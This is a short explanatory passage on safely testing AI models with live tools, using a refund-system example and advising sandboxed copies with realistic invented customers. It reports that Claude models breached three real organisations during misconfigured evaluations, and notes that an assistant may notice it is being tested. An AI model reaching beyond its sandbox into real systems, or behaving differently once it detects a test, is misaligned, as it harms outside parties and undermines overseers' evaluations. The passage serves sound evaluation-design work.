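Testing a model with live tools can cause real damage. If the shop replays a refund request with the live refund system connected, the customer may get her money twice. Williams and colleagues point out that giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

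The shop can avoid this by connecting the assistant to a copy of the refund system that contains invented customers, after checking that the copy can't send money or emails. The invented details should be realistic, because if every customer is called Test User and lives at 1 Example Street, the assistant may well notice that it's being tested.
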